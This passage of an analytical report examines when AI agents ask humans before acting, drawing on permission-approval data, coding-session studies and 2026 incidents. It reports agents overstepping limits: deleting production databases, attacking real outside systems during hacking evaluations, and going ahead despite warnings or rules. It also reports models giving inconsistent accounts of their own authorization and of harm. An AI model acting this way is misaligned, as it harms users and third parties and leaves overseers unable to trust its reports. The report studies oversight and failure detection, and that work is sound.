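On the programming interface, Claude judged that a human was involved in 87 percent of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. It rated 0.8 percent of actions as irreversible, or about 8,000 in the sample.

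### Which questions change what happens

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of requests for permission to carry out a single action, but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent proposed. On average, the agent had to make about 33 permission requests to get one rejection, but propose fewer than three plans. If both kinds of interruption were equally annoying, asking about plans would be a far better use of people's attention, unless the rejected actions were much more harmful than the rejected plans.

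Users may also have more to contribute to plans than to how they are carried out. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it.

Users can approve 97 percent of requests without paying attention. Ideally, the 3 percent they reject would be exactly the harmful actions, but rejecting 3 percent at random would produce the same approval rate. To test whether people pay attention, Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6 percent of these commands, with the share falling from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89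 percent of the same commands but, as the developer Simon Willison notes, would have let the other 11 percent through.

Anthropic published these results to support making the classifier the default. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects. Still, the steep decline over a session is a reason not to assume that a person who is asked for permission will notice a dangerous action.

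### Records from outside the developer

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions, mostly with Claude Code, from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. It found that agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification, while users interrupted in 4.5 percent of turns and objected to the agent's output in 45.7 percent. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding, since an agent can ask more often than users interrupt and still ask rarely. The objections suggest that a lot of correction happens after the agent has finished a turn.

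Better questions from coding agents would prevent only some of developers' objections to their work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what the agent had done. In 27 percent of these episodes, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. In 44 percent of those misreadings, the request had left out something important and the agent had filled the gap with a plausible guess. One agent took "pagination" to mean endless scrolling, when the developer wanted separate pages.

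Misread requests with such a gap therefore account for about 12 percent of all episodes. In 38 percent, the agent broke a rule the developer had stated, so it already had the information. In benchmarks, some agents likewise had a warning and carried on. The 12 percent is a rough figure because a language model assigned these labels too, and it matched human experts on the cause of an episode 72 percent of the time.

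### Gaps that leave no trace

Tang and colleagues count a failure only if the developer objected in the conversation, so their data leave out problems that developers quietly fix themselves or never notice. The most dangerous aliased cases are likely to be missing for this reason. If the disk agent deletes 1,000 volumes labelled "test", about 50 of them will hold live data, but the log will show 1,000 quick deletions with no questions or complaints. The owners may discover the loss weeks later, outside the conversation.

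The triage records are more informative in this respect than coding logs, because a doctor made a decision about every patient, including those a model could have handled alone. The researchers also had outcomes for both admitted and discharged patients. A coding log shows the user's opinion mainly where the agent stopped or the user stepped in.

Logs also don't record what would have happened if the agent had asked more or less often. Comparing sessions with and without questions can be misleading, because agents ask more on harder tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. Without asking, the agent succeeds on 90 percent of easy tasks and 50 percent of hard ones, and asking raises each rate by 5 percentage points. If it asks on 10 percent of easy tasks and 40 percent of hard ones, it succeeds in 63 percent of sessions with questions and 74 percent of sessions without them.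 Asking would appear to lower the success rate, even though it helps on both easy and hard tasks.

A developer could avoid this error by randomly choosing which of several similar tasks require the agent to ask. The developer could also have a person check a random sample of the actions the agent was about to take without asking, to find gaps that nobody noticed. The sample would have to be large enough to include rare cases, and the reviewer would need more information than the agent has.

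## Incidents in which an agent mistook one situation for another

In several incidents reported in 2026, an agent confused two situations that called for different actions, although it could easily have obtained the evidence to tell them apart or already had it in its record. Such a mistake can be discovered through the damage it causes, even if it leaves no trace in the agent's log.

### Two deleted databases

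PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car-rental businesses. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers relied on. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy for testing. When its login details did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.

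The agent treated a volume that production depended on as if it belonged only to staging. When asked to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume and had not read the hosting provider's documentation. Either check would probably have taken minutes, while the accident disrupted the business for 30 hours. Counting only those hours, a ten-minute check saves time on average if more than one in 180 such deletions would affect live data.

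Crane had not asked for any deletion and would presumably have refused this one. The agent used an access token that Crane had created for managing web addresses. Crane did not know that the token could also delete volumes, and would probably have said no if the agent had asked whether it could harm production. Asking for permission to delete the volume would have worked better.

The agent's instructions told it never to run destructive version-control commands unless the user asked for them. They did not mention storage volumes, but the agent later wrote that deleting a volume was far worse. Crane concludes that written rules are only advice to a model, and that the hosting provider should require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. Such a confirmation would stop an agent even when it has no doubts.

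In July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 wiped the live database of a developer's personal website. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells the developer's Reddit post for a Russian security news site. The agent was using a tool that compares versions of a database's structure. The tool empties a scratch database before it starts, and the agent gave it the address of the live one instead. The reset emptied all 22 tables, including users and reviews. The developer could recover much of the data from backups and other sources, but still had to rebuild the site.

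The developer knew which database was live, and the agent could have compared the two addresses with little effort. But Antipov's account is consistent with two mistakes. The agent may have mistaken the live database for a scratch one, or it may have known the database was live but not that the tool would empty it. In the second case, the agent needed to read the tool's documentation, because asking whether the database was live would not have helped. Read-only access, which Antipov recommends as the default, would have prevented the loss in either case.

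### Tests that reached real systems

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its models broke into other organizations' systems. All four happened during hacking exercises, in which a model had to find hidden data belonging to a fictional target. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

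The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered a similar incident in July 2026. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 targeted a real software maintainer who was not part of the exercise. AISI (2026) found that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

| Model | Situations it confused | What could have separated them | Would a human have known? |
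|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, Anthropic's test | A simulated internet and the real one | Signs of real systems in its own record | Not at first, because the testers also thought it was offline |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Other contestants' practice machines and strangers' systems | The name of a real company, which it noticed late | Yes, if shown the name |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company that had agreed to take part and one that had not | Finding out who had given permission | Yes, the organizers |
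| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | A practice machine and a stranger's system | Finding out who owned the machine | Yes, the organizers |
| Mythos 5, AISI's test | A simulated maintainer and a real one | Asking the testers | Yes, the testers |

Each of Anthropic's runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so pausing to ask one question would have added little time. However, no human took part once a run had started, so the models could only keep looking or stop.

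In the first case, asking might not have helped, because a tester who believed the prompt would have wrongly told Mythos 5 that it was offline. Somebody would have had to inspect the network to find the mistake.

After its assigned target shut down, the internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It read 31 percent of its observations as signs of a real system. When Anthropic showed a separate copy of the model the same observations one at a time, that copy read 66 percent of them that way. The model reached the wrong conclusion in 75 percent of replays of this stage, so the original error was not just bad luck.

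Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When Anthropic paused the run and asked, the model said 89 percent of the time that the company was real, but 75 percent of the time it also said it had authorization. The company had nearly the same name as the fictional target, and the model took it to be part of the exercise. In replays, the model raised ownership or permission in its reasoning only 1.5 percent of the time. More evidence that the company was real could not have corrected the mistake, because the model already believed it was.

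A working way to stop might have prevented some of the damage. The early Opus 4.6 recognized that it could no longer complete its task and tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's software blocked the command. It tried seven more times during the run and attacked a third party between attempts. Anthropic also replayed the research model's run with a new instruction that let the model end an impossible task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. When the replay began after the target had shut down, the model quit within four turns every time. It quit within ten turns only 40 percent of the time when the replay began while it was debating whether the internet was real.

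### Information that did not change the action

Some of the models had the information they needed and went ahead. Anthropic took each output from Mythos 5's run and showed it in isolation to separate copies of the model, which labelled 79 percent of the outputs as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified about 1 percent of them as real.

Anthropic and AISI both tested what would have changed the models' behaviour by restarting runs from a chosen point with altered information. They used simulated systems so that nobody would be harmed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's version. AISI made up to 16 edits to the model's own summary of its work so far, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. The table shows how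 often the models went ahead in both sets of replays.

| Model | Added information | Went ahead without it | Went ahead with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, Anthropic's test | Signs that the system was real | about 45% | about 45% |
| Mythos 5, AISI's test | 16 edits indicating that the target was real | 100% | 100% |
| Mythos 5, AISI's test | An instruction not to attack, on top of the 16 edits | 100% | 12% |
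| Opus 4.7 | A record of the company's registration | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note prohibiting access | 69% | 0% |

Signs that the system was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote, but it still attacked. The share of Anthropic's replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. In AISI's replays, it took about four edits for the model to answer more than half the time that the attack would do harm and was outside the exercise.

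Information has no value to an agent if it never changes what the agent does, and ignoring some of the information can be almost as bad as ignoring all of it. If the disk agent ran its perfect check but ignored 17 percent of the warnings, it would lose the whole net gain of 8.5 from checking.

Prohibitions worked better than most facts, although the 12 percent in the table comes from only 3 attacks in 25 runs, so the true attack rate could be between about 3 and 31 percent. Telling Mythos 5 that the host was live on the public internet also worked. When Anthropic added a line with this fact to the latest output, the model always abandoned its original route, though in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

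Where the information appeared may explain part of the difference, since AISI put its edits in a summary of earlier work. Anthropic found that a reminder of the exercise's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40 percent when the model had taken three turns since. A warning at the moment of a dangerous action should therefore work better than one at the start of a long task.

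The replays were in fact simulated, so a model that recognized this would have been right to think that nobody could be harmed. But Mythos 5 answered, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person, and disbelief in the edits would not explain that answer. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that the model's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often invalid. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers who use such assistants have these files too.

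Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, because every invalid reason they found supported carrying on. They suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but could not test this without access to the training data. Anthropic, which had access, found no single cause.

Other models besides Mythos 5 also acted in ways that conflicted with their answers. Six of the seven models in AISI's replays often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which may have held back partly because it suspected it was in a safety test.

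AISI also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 attempted a full attack on an outsider in 60 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and the other six models in 8 percent or fewer. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89 percent of its runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. GPT-5.5 never completed an attack, but its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the task, so it might go ahead where the obstacles are smaller.

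### When every car asks at once

Waymo's driverless cars ask for human help more readily than the models in these tests, and this caused a different problem when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco on December 20, 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that up to 130,000 customers lost power and that Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

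Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request human confirmation that this is safe. On one day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions. Requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and the delays added to the congestion.

Waymo's cars could not always tell a junction that was safe to cross from one that was not, such as one where police were directing traffic. A human looking at the junction could often have told them. It was reasonable for each individual car to ask, but the wait for an answer depended on how many others were asking. Suppose Waymo's staff can answer 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, few cars wait long. At 60, the queue grows by 20 every minute, so after half an hour a new request has 600 others ahead of it and waits 15 minutes.

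A car that stops in a junction to wait for an answer blocks everyone behind it, even though stopping is normally the cautious choice. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Mayor Daniel Lurie said the city had heard of Waymo cars blocking some emergency vehicles. He asked the company's chief executive to take the cars off the road, and the company complied. Tow-truck operators said they had spent hours moving the cars.

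According to a comment from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, some of the cars were blocking each other. Staff might therefore have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately. Answering the oldest request first could send a car into another that was still waiting.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. A power cut explains thousands of dark lights at once, and telling every car about it takes far less staff time than answering each request. But this information does not show whether a particular junction is safe. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how often human answers had prevented mistakes, which Waymo does not report. Waymo also does not say how many requests the cars made or how long they waited,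 so the 7,000 crossings do not show how often asking failed.

### What incident reports can establish

An incident report can show that a failure is possible, but rarely how common it is. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way its user had not wanted. That is 2.7 percent of the posts, but not a failure rate, because people choose what to post and seldom write about routine successes. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice. If they are right, public reports may leave out many of the worst cases.

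AISI's tests are unusual because the total number of runs is known. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes such actions to Mythos 5 in nine of its 43 runs. If both organizations counted in the same way, the rate was 21 percent for Mythos 5 and about 1 percent for the other models together. These rates apply to hacking tasks with open internet access and the usual safeguards switched off, so they do not predict how often such actions happen in ordinary use.

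Even a developer with complete records can miss incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a fourth because it had overlooked the set of transcripts containing it. In a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, it found no others as serious. Dividing four by 481 million would give a meaninglessly low rate, because most of those transcripts came from work in which such an incident could not have happened.

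Accident reports alone also cannot show that asking would have helped. Suppose agents carry out 95 percent of deletions without asking. Then even if asking made no difference, 95 percent of accidental deletions would be by agents that hadn't asked. To learn whether asking helps, we would also need to know about the cases in which an agent asked, including those in which a human stopped the deletion.

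Reports of these incidents also contain errors. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrongly states that Anthropic operates Cursor. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), blames a misinterpreted task and lists significant data loss. But Crane describes an unrequested repair, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both Crane and the hosting provider said the data was later recovered. Some reports cannot be checked. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covers an agent that allegedly deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, but its source is a Reddit post that no longer exists.

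An agent's own explanation is weak evidence of why it made a mistake. Crane presents the PocketOS agent's answer as a written confession. Parts of it, such as which documents the agent had not read, can be checked against the log of its commands, but the log can't show whether it "guessed", and a model may say that only because of how it was questioned. Opus 4.7 usually said yes when Anthropic asked whether it had authorization, but conceded every time that it had none when Anthropic then asked who had granted it. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers, but in 27 percent when the question described the answer as a private note the operators would not read.

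Anthropic at first relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their situation. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which it published in July, attributed the attacks mainly to operational failures because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, after the replays showed that the models often acted the same way when they had evidence that a system was real. Replays that change one fact at a time are better evidence of the cause than the models' statements, but the models may notice that they are in a simulation, and other language models grade most of the results. Nobody has published a comparable test of the PocketOS deletion, so it is unclear whether labeling the volume "production" would have stopped the agent.
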